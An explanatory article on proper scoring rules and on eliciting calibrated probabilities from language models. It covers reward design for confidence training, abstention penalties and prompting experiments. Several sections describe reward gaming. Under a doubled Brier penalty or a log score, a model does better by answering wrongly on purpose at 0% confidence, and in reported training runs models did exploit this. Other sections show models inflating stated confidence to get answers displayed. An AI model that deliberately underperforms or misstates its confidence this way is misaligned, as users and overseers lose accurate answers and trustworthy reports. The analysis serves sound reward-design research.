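Suppose a forecaster states a probability *c* of rain and receives f(c) if it rains and g(c) if it stays dry. If the real chance is *p*, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in *p*. The line for "80%" rises as rain becomes more likely. The highest line at a given *p* gives the best expected score a forecaster can get there, which we can call G(p). G is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. If the rule is proper, the highest line at *p* is the one for the report c = p. Each line therefore touches G at its own report and never rises above it, which makes it a tangent.

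The argument also works in reverse. Draw any convex curve G and use its tangents to set the rewards. The tangent at *c* has some height at p = 1, which becomes the reward if it rains, and some height at p = 0, which becomes the reward if it doesn't:

f(c) = G(c) + (1 − c) G′(c)

g(c) = G(c) − c G′(c)

A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *c* has an expected score equal to the height at *p* of the tangent to the convex curve G at *c*. This can't exceed G(*p*), so the honest report is best, and it is the only best report if the curve has no straight stretches. A false report lowers the expected score by the gap between the curve and the tangent at *p*.

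For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and the gap is (c − p)². For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the gap is the relative entropy that Cooke's accuracy test also uses. A third common rule, the spherical score, is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, divided by √(c² + (1 − c)²). For this rule, G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²).

Savage (1971) built a theory of personal probability on this correspondence in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in 1956 McCarthy characterized the proper rules for events with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery later completed the result for more general forecasts.

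Convexity also explains why proper rules reward discrimination as well as calibration. In the made-up city, forecasts based on the morning sky had a better average Brier score than a constant 30%. On a convex curve, the average height at two points is never below the height at the average of those points, so information about the event can't lower an honest forecaster's expected reward.

### A scoring rule as a collection of bets

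*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) describes the same rules in another way. If a ticket costs *t* and pays 1 when it rains, someone who believes the chance of rain is *p* expects to gain *p* − *t* by buying it. They should buy if *t* is below *p* and refuse if it is above.

Now imagine a dealer with tickets at every price from 0 to 1. Instead of asking about each ticket, the dealer asks for one number *c* and sells the forecaster every ticket that costs less than *c*. A forecaster who states a number below *p* misses some good tickets, and one who states a number above *p* ends up with some bad ones. The honest number gets all the good tickets and none of the bad ones. If m(t) is the density of tickets at price *t*, the rewards are

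f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) m(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t m(t) dt

Apart from payments that don't depend on the report, every proper rule has this form. For the log score, the sums have to start from a price above zero to stay finite. The density m(t) is the second derivative of G, so a rule has more tickets where G bends more sharply.

The bets correspond to decisions that people might make with a forecast. One person carries an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%, and another cancels a concert if it is above 70%. A developer who picks a scoring rule in effect decides how much each of these thresholds matters. The Brier score has a density of 2 at every threshold. The log score has a density of 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1% and 99%. The spherical score has its highest density, 2.8, at 50% and falls to about 1 near 0% and 100%.

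The rules have different units, so the table scales each one to make stating 60% for a real chance of 50% cost 1.

| Real chance | Stated | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 11% | 1 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| 11% | 1% | 1 | 8.3 | 0.42 |
| 11% | 0% | 1.2 | infinite | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.69 | 0.003 |

The penalties near 100% mirror those near 0%. The bottom row matters for rare disasters because someone scored by the Brier rule has almost no reason to work out whether a chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, although a tenfold error could ruin an insurer. The log score gives them a reason, but a single 0% for something that then happens outweighs any number of good forecasts. People who use the log score therefore often limit how close to 0% or 100% a report can go.

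### When the model also chooses the answer

When a model answers a question, *p* is the chance that its answer is right. The model usually can't raise *p* much, but it can always lower it to zero by writing nonsense.

Used alone, the Brier reward gives a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between. If that probability is 70% when the model tries, its expected reward is −0.21, whereas writing gibberish and reporting 0% confidence gives a reward of 0.

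The obvious repair is to add a point for being right. The expected reward for an answer with chance *p* and a stated confidence *c* is then

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The best report is still c = p, and the best expected reward is now p². Since p² increases with p from 0 to 1, a model that states its confidence honestly always has a higher expected reward for an answer that is more likely to be right.

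The size of the penalty matters, though. If the developer doubles it, perhaps to emphasize calibration, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being correct becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which still earns zero. If the reward is a correctness point plus the log score, the deliberately wrong answer does better whenever *p* is below about 0.648.

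| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Point + Brier | Point + doubled Brier | Point + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rewards make honest confidence the best report for a given answer, but only the one that combines the point with the ordinary Brier penalty also makes the best available answer always worth giving.

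With the doubled penalty, the expected score falls as p rises from 0 to 0.25, and only then starts to rise. A model with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.08, and making its answer slightly worse would lower that score, to −0.105 at 35%. It gains only if it cuts its chance of being right below 10%, and it gains most by cutting it to zero. If the chance starts at 20%, even a slight cut raises the expected score. Training usually changes a model in small steps, so the model might find the loophole more easily on questions where it already has little chance of being right.

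### The condition for rewarding both

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved that when the reward is the correctness point minus the Brier penalty, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also proved that, among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

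They also gave a condition for other scoring rules. Suppose the model gets λ points for a right answer, minus a proper penalty S(c, 1) if it is right and S(c, 0) if it is wrong. The reward encourages better answers if

S(c, 1) − S(c, 0) ≤ λ for every stated confidence c

For a better answer never to lower the expected reward, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of stated confidence. If a right answer with stated confidence *c* earns f(c), a wrong one earns g(c), and the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is g(c) + p[f(c) − g(c)]. As long as the bracket isn't negative, raising *p* can't lower the expected reward, whatever confidence the model states. If the bracket is negative at some *c*, a model whose real chance of being right is about *c* loses expected reward by improving its answer slightly.

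For the Brier penalty, the difference is 1 − 2c. It is largest when the stated confidence is 0%, where it equals 1, so one correctness point is just enough. One point is also enough for the spherical score. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no finite number of points is enough.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, removed the assumption that the correctness reward is a fixed number of points. They allowed any smooth functions f and g. An honest report is the best one for every *p* only if the slope of the expected reward is zero at c = p:

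p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

This implies that f′(c) = (1 − c) m(c) and g′(c) = −c m(c) for some function m, which is again the ticket density. Tan and colleagues' theorem also requires that m is never negative and that a right answer at a stated confidence of 0% earns at least as much as a wrong answer at 0%. If m is also positive everywhere, only the honest report maximizes expected reward, and a better answer always has a strictly higher expected reward.

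Comparing right and wrong answers at 0% is enough because a higher stated confidence buys more tickets, which raises the reward for being right and lowers the reward for being wrong. A right answer's advantage is therefore smallest at 0%, and a proposed reward passes the test if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. With the ordinary Brier penalty and one point for a right answer, both answers earn zero at 0%, so the reward just passes. With the doubled penalty, a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so it fails. A plain correctness reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) passes, but only in the weaker sense, because it gives the same reward for every stated confidence.

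Tan and colleagues also found that they could keep the log score by multiplying it by about 0.19 and not letting stated confidence fall below 1/202, or about 0.5%. At that floor, a right answer earns zero and a wrong one slightly less. The floor keeps the model out of the range where a wrong answer would earn more than a right one.

If the model can state only certain values, such as multiples of 10%, then either the value just below the true probability or the one just above it is a best report, so rounding does little harm.

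Once a model has written "Tigris", the answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. In practice, the real chance *p* is the share of right answers among all the cases that the model can't tell apart. The theorem also counts an answer as right if the grader marks it right. If an automatic checker marks 5% of right answers wrong, a model that is certain of its answer does best by stating 95%.

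Training is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but models in Tan and colleagues' training runs did exploit the loophole, learning to give up under some of the rewards that fail the test.

### Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Exams have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, want tests of language models to do the same. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know".

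Two OpenAI models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

In the scheme Kalai and colleagues propose, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting *t* from each and dividing by 1 − t gives an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with chance *p* of being right should answer if

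p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t.

| Answer only if more likely than | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The right threshold depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini under this kind of rule.

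A single threshold reveals little about a model's confidence, since a model that answers when the threshold is 75% could be 76% or 99% confident. But the penalty is closely related to a probability score, because answering at threshold *t* is the same bet as buying Schervish's ticket at price *t*, with the stakes divided by 1 − *t*. Asking for a stated confidence *c* is like having the model take the exam at every threshold at once, answering at thresholds below *c* and abstaining at the rest.

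If every threshold counts equally, the total reward is *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If threshold *t* instead has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the rewards are 2*c* − *c*² and −*c*². Damani and colleagues' scheme, which gives a point for correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty, has the same rewards, since 1 − (1 − *c*)² = 2*c* − *c*². Their scheme is therefore a weighted sum of exams with penalties. Tan and colleagues prove that any smooth reward that passes their test, even in the weaker sense, is a weighted sum of abstention penalties plus one fixed reward for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the first is at least as large as the second.

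The weights still matter when a model is unsure of its own confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under the Brier version, stating either 90% or 50% instead of 70% lowers the expected score by 0.04. With equal weight on every threshold, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Equal weights make the loss from overconfidence almost three times the loss from underconfidence in this example, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows so steeply at high thresholds. A developer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence might prefer them.

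### When the report earns something besides its score

So far the stated probability has affected only the score, but in real use it often affects other outcomes too. A person rating a chatbot's replies may prefer confident ones, and a company may hide replies with low confidence. If a high rating or being shown to users has any value for the model, the honest report is usually no longer the best one.

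Suppose a model's reward contains a Brier penalty with weight *w*, plus a bonus of *b* times its stated confidence *r*. The part of the expected reward that depends on *r* is

−w(r − p)² + b r

Its slope is −2w(r − p) + b, which is zero at

r = p + b/(2w)

With *w* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, a model with a 70% chance of being right should state 80%, and one with a 50% chance should state 60%. Someone who knew *b* and *w* could recover the real chance by subtracting ten points, but only from reports below 100%, because every real chance of 90% or more leads to a report of 100%.

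A larger *w* reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The developer also has to raise the correctness reward along with *w*, because if the Brier penalty is worth more than the correctness point, the model can score higher by giving deliberately wrong answers.

Adding a smooth bonus that depends only on the report makes the honest report suboptimal for some probabilities, unless the bonus is constant. Under a smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected score is zero at the honest report, r = *p*. Adding a bonus B(r) changes that slope to B′(p). The honest report can therefore remain best at every *p* only if B′(p) is zero everywhere, which means the bonus is the same whatever the model reports.

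A threshold is a more realistic kind of bonus. Suppose a company shows an answer to users only if the model's stated confidence is at least 80%, and the model receives a bonus of 0.04 when its answer is shown. Raising the report from *p* to 80% increases the expected Brier penalty by (0.8 − *p*)², which is less than the bonus for every *p* between 60% and 80%. The model's best strategy is to report exactly 80% for all of those answers and *p* for the rest.

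If the chances in that band are evenly spread, the answers marked 80% are right only about 70% of the time. The company would see many reports at exactly 80% and none between 60% and 80%, which is a fairly clear sign of the problem. It could respond by raising the bar to 100%, but the model would then exaggerate every chance above 80% to 100%. The company would show the answers it wanted to show, but users could no longer tell an 81% answer from a 99% one.

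Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. If a model gains from acting, and must state high confidence to act without approval, it can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous all at once on tasks it can't do reliably.

### Decisions, contests and self-fulfilling forecasts

Economists and computer scientists had already found a similar problem in settings without an explicit bonus. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm (2010) considered someone who asks an expert how likely each of several options is to succeed, chooses the most promising one, and scores the expert on the result. Nobody finds out how the other options would have turned out.

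Say treatment A has a 50% chance of working and treatment B has a 10% chance. If the expert is honest, the doctor chooses A and the expert's expected Brier reward is −0.25. If the expert claims that A has only a 5% chance, the doctor chooses B and the expected reward is −0.09. The expert gets a higher expected reward by steering the doctor away from the better treatment, and the lie isn't exposed because A is never tried. A model can similarly replace an uncertain outcome with a more predictable one by answering wrongly on purpose.

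Adding a point for success helps here too. The expert then expects a score of 0.25 if the doctor uses A and at most 0.01 if the doctor uses B. But the expert could state 10% or 40% for B and get the same score, since the doctor never tries B. Othman and Sandholm showed that honesty can't be strictly best when the decision maker always takes the top option.

Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, avoid this problem by making the decision partly random. The decision maker commits in advance to giving every option some chance, then divides the expert's score by the chance of the option actually taken. Suppose the doctor uses the better-looking treatment 98% of the time and the other 2% of the time. In the expert's expected score, each treatment's score is multiplied by its probability of use and divided by that same probability. The probabilities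 cancel, so the expert can't gain by steering the choice and has a reason to be honest about both treatments.

Randomizing means knowingly giving two patients in a hundred the treatment that looks worse. Their results count fifty times as much in the expert's score, which makes the score very noisy. Randomizing also removes only the incentive that comes from the scoring. If the expert owns shares in the company that makes treatment B, the expert still gains from recommending it. Similarly, randomizing wouldn't help with a model that gains directly from having its answers shown.

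Contests can distort reports even when the forecasts don't affect what happens. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski and colleagues, 2023) examines competitions in which only the forecaster with the best score wins a prize. Suppose two people both believe an event is 70% likely, and the first reports 70%. If the second also reports 70%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If the second reports 75%, the second wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a worse expected score but a better chance of winning. A leaderboard on which only the top model gets attention could give model developers a similar reason to prefer extreme forecasts.

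Witkowski and colleagues solved this by awarding the prize by lottery, with a better score giving a forecaster a better chance of winning. The method resembles the binarized scoring rules used with human subjects and has a similar drawback, since the best forecaster doesn't always win.

The hardest case may be a forecast that changes the event itself. If a widely trusted source says a bank is likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's belief after publication. They showed that ordinary proper scoring rules generally don't make the fixed point the best report.

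Suppose, for example, that the chance that the bank fails is 20% plus 0.6 times the published probability. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%, and its expected Brier reward is −0.25. Publishing 0% makes the real chance 20%, and publishing 100% makes it 80%. In both cases the expected reward is −0.20. The accurate forecast therefore has the worst expected score, and the forecaster does best by publishing 0% or 100%, causing either calm or panic.

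When the published forecast has less influence on the outcome, the harm is smaller, but an honest report still doesn't get the best expected score. If the chance of failure is 10% plus 0.2 times the published figure, the accurate forecast is 12.5%, but the best report is 0%, even though the chance of failure is then 10%.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a forecast's influence is limited, one can design scoring rules whose best reports are as close to accurate as one likes. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

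## Prompting experiments: how the question changes the number

Most people who want a probability from a language model can't train it with a scoring rule, so they can only change the prompt. Researchers have therefore kept the model fixed and tested whether the number changes, and whether it improves, when they reword the question, change the scale, allow more reasoning or tell the model that its answer will be scored.

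### Early results and why they disagreed

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed models a proposed answer and read the probability of the token "True", while Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues asked chat models, without further training, for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. The stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, estimated by sampling. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of asking and found persistent overconfidence. They got better results from agreement among repeated answers than from stated confidence.

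Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers take the measurements. Kim and Kang gave Tian and colleagues' prompt to open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then rescored the resulting answers after different prompts. When the answers followed a bare question, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence. When they followed the prompt that had produced them, the token score rose to 0.757, above stated confidence. Most of the increase came from adding an instruction to answer briefly, which has nothing to do with confidence.

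Stated confidence was poorly calibrated in every comparison, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.433. Kim and Kang also supplied answers and asked the models only for the probability that each was correct. The models gave correct answers barely more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and their stated confidence changed with how a correct answer was written.

### Scales and favourite numbers

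When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they use very few of the numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common figures made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

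Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They measured discrimination with meta-d′, a statistic from psychology that compares how often right and wrong answers receive a confidence above a fixed cut-off. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ rose from 1.84 on the usual scale to 1.92 on a scale from 0 to 20. It also rose for the other five models and for a seventh, Llama 3 8B, added as a check. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the worst result for every model.

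The gain from the 0–20 scale is small, and part of it could come from the cut-offs, which were at 90% and 95% of the scale. A reply of 95 out of 100 is exactly at a cut-off, so the result can depend on whether a common reply is counted as above or below it.

Models also adapted poorly to unusual scales. If 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, a model that is 50% confident should answer 80. Instead, the answers clustered near the top of the scale, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ dropped to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the range 21% of the time. The models seem to have habitual ways of expressing confidence in numbers, and changing the endpoints only partly overrides them.

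Replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models, including GPT-5.4, described probabilities they were given. Each model received a hundred sampled probabilities for an event and chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when given the same input again, but they sometimes chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They did even worse when describing how uncertain the prediction was. Giving them the summary figures directly made them less sensitive to the topic (cancer, floods, restaurants) but didn't fix the ordering errors.

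### Five estimates instead of one

Elicitation protocols for people often ask for several figures, on the theory that this makes them consider more possibilities. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this idea on models available in October and November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang compared a prompt that asked for a single probability with one that asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and took the weighted average of the five.

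In one example, the question was how likely it was that Tomasz, described as a keen birdwatcher, drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.925%, which is practically the same.

The first stage of the study had 45 tests fixed in advance, and 11 confirmed an effect in the expected direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had said would matter, and it was an increase in error. When told that an event had happened, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave it a probability further below 100% if it had to provide five estimates.

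Later experiments, run through a different interface, measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Some of the problems had an exact answer. If 1% of people have a disease, for example, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, then a person who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having it. Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error on such problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The added error came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates themselves. Asking the model to briefly work through the arithmetic brought the error close to zero.

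Smaller response scales also increased the error in Jhang's experiments, although they made models less likely to repeat a percentage from the prompt. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Dai and Wang's result. A coarse scale loses little information when a model has only a vague idea whether it is right, but it forces the model to round when the correct answer is a figure like 8.3%.

The evidence on anchoring is mixed. According to Jhang's review, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that larger models and those trained to reason were less influenced by a number in the prompt, but Lou and Sun (2026) found that the effect persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the number.

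### Intervals that miss

The largest errors appear when researchers ask for a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics on personality, health and jobs. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data so that models couldn't just recall a published figure. Each model gave a best estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned.

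Human experts are overconfident too, but 95% intervals that contain the true value only 65% of the time are a bad result for people, and every model here did much worse. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. The wording may also explain some of the models' low coverage. One question asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without giving a cut-off, though a careful respondent would widen the interval to allow for that. The phrase "95% confidence interval" may also have misled the models. In a survey report, it usually covers only sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for 500 people. A model that followed this convention would leave out most of its uncertainty.

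Bigger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning brought no consistent gain. Hobor and colleagues ran nine of the models at low, medium and high effort where the settings allowed. Across the nine, the intervals widened with effort but coverage didn't change significantly. GPT-5.2 did improve, and its median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 37% at high effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner appeared to get worse with more effort, but at low effort it used up its budget on reasoning and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. The ones it did answer were probably easier.

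Web search also did badly in a small trial, raising the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The exact statistics weren't published anywhere, so searches may have returned similar figures for a different group or year.

One might hope that a model would at least widen its interval when asked for more certainty. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage barely depended on the level requested:

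| Level requested | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the intervals GPT-4o-mini stated | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Coverage predicted by a "perception tunnel" of 65% | 58.5% | 62% | 64% |
| Coverage of intervals built from its token probabilities | 85% | 89% | 90% |

Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is a "perception tunnel", in which the model has a full range of possible answers but works each time from only a randomly chosen slice of it. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval within it covers 0.99 × 65%, or about 64%, and asking for more certainty can never raise coverage above 65%. The table uses the slice size that fits the results, so the agreement between the hypothesis and the results is weak evidence. A simpler explanation is that the model treats both "90%" and "99%" as requests for a fairly wide range, much as O'Hagan's taxi passengers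 gave the same journey time for "95% sure" and "almost sure".

For the bottom row, Epstein and colleagues had the model answer with a single whole number, the power of ten. They built each interval by adding the most probable numbers until their combined token probability reached the requested level. These intervals were still too narrow, but much less so. The model's token probabilities therefore contained information about its uncertainty that was missing from its stated intervals.

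Changing the form of the answer hasn't helped much either. In *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), models gave a probability distribution for each of 178 statistics about health, company finance and salaries. The researchers compared asking for the distribution's mathematical parameters with asking for five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. They also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the temperature or reasoning effort. None of these changes made a meaningful difference for o4-mini or GPT-4o.

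Renda and colleagues also found that models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about salaries. Telling a model to widen all its intervals would therefore make some of them worse. The estimates were rough, typically about as accurate as an average of five randomly chosen patients, companies or job advertisements.

Neither study tested the four-step format that helped human experts, in which people give the limits first and then say how confident they are. None of these interval experiments included the models of autumn 2026.

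### Correcting intervals with known answers

If a model's intervals are too narrow in a consistent way, someone with enough known answers can stretch them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for working out how far. Like Cooke's test of experts, it needs questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Hobor and colleagues applied it separately to each combination of model, effort level and dataset:

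1. Set aside 30% of the questions for calibration and keep the other 70% for testing.
2. For each calibration question, divide the model's error (the distance between its best estimate and the truth) by the width of its interval.
3. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest. With *n* calibration questions, take the one at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and call it *q*.
4. For each test question, replace the model's interval with its best estimate plus or minus *q* times the original width.

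In an invented example, a model estimates that 20% of some group smoke, with an interval from 18% to 22%. The true figure is 30%, so the error is 10 points, the width is 4, and the ratio is 2.5. Suppose that sorting all the ratios gives a *q* of 3. On a new question, the model estimates 40%, with an interval from 37% to 43%. The width is 6, so the corrected interval is 40% plus or minus 18 points, or 22% to 58%, which is six times as wide as the original.

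The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. The chance that this ratio is no larger than *q* is therefore at least 95%, however badly the model judges its own uncertainty. In Hobor and colleagues' test, coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the intervals can be too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones. It also fails if the new questions differ from those used for calibration, for example if an analyst calibrates on salaries and then asks about disease.

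The correction also requires a fair number of questions with known answers. With 100 questions per dataset, Hobor and colleagues had about 30 for calibration. The rank needed for 95% coverage is 0.95 × 31, rounded up to 30, so the correction depends only on the worst of the 30 ratios. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, the required rank exceeds the number of ratios, and no finite interval carries the 95% guarantee.

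Epstein and colleagues used a variant that adds the same amount to both ends of every interval, based on how far the truth fell outside the calibration intervals. This brought coverage close to the requested level. At the 99% level, it also cut the average interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, by 59%, because the reduction in misses far outweighed the added width.

Neither version gives the model new knowledge. Hobor and colleagues' correction multiplies every interval width in a group by the same factor, so an interval that was narrow relative to the others stays relatively narrow, even if the model's confidence was unjustified.

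### One question at a time or all at once

Someone who wants several related estimates, such as sales for each month of next year, can ask for each one in a separate conversation or for all of them in one reply. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed that this choice changes the answers. They gave six models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other points. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Lei and Cooper measured uncertainty from token probabilities and the spread of repeated answers, not from stated percentages.

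When a model gave all its values in a single reply, each value depended on the ones it had already written. The resulting curves were coherent but fitted the given points less closely than answers to separate questions did. Warning the model that the data didn't determine a unique curve made the separate answers spread out, especially where many different curves were still possible. An unrelated warning had little effect, so the models were responding to the content of the first one. That warning had much less effect on single replies.

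Asking for several estimates in one reply rather than in separate conversations can change the uncertainty of their total, even if the uncertainty of each estimate stays the same. If ten costs each have a standard deviation of $1 million, their total has a standard deviation of about $3.2 million when the errors are independent, as answers from separate conversations imply, and $10 million when they are perfectly correlated. A list in a single reply can reflect correlations between the costs, though not necessarily the right ones.

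Answers to separate questions can also contradict each other. The chance that two things are both true can't exceed the chance of either one. Jhang cites a finding by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) that GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. Lei and Cooper's models could also make different predictions after seeing the same points in a different order, which wouldn't happen with a standard statistical model.

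### Announcing a score

It isn't obvious why announcing a score in a prompt should affect a model's forecast. The model receives no payment for a good forecast and no penalty for a poor one, and nothing in the conversation changes its parameters.

Announcing a scoring rule might still work in other ways. The model's training text includes forecasts by people who expected to be scored, and mentioning scoring could lead the model to write more like them. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a model told to minimize squared error may work out which report does that. But that report is the probability the model believes, which a plain request already asks for. The announcement also gives the model no new evidence about the question.

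Yamin and colleagues compared a plain request for the probability of a diagnosis with one that announced a squared-error score. They used 200 cases from each of four medical datasets and repeated each request five times. For GPT-5 at both minimal and high reasoning effort, and for DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two prompts was about as large as the ordinary variation between repeats of the plain one. Llama 4 Scout's figures moved considerably more, but the comparison measured only the size of the change, not whether the figures became more accurate. Announcing a score appears to have very little effect on the other models, whereas Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's human participants gave worse answers when they saw how their payment worked.

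Telling a model the scoring rule is different from showing it its past scores. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For each question, the model chose an answer and stated a confidence *c* between 25% and 99%. It received 30 × log₂(4*c*) points if it was right and 30 × log₂(4(1 − *c*)/3) if it was wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. This is a version of the log score, so it is strictly proper.

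Fang and colleagues then put a record of the game at the start of each new prompt. It listed every answer, confidence and score, and labelled the model "overconfident" if its average confidence was more than five points above its accuracy. The full method also added the sentence "Let's think step by step." They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, o3-mini, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b, with questions on academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. These are the averages:

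| Prompt | Share right | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 | 94.6% |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 | 90.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 | 94.4% |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 | 90.4% |

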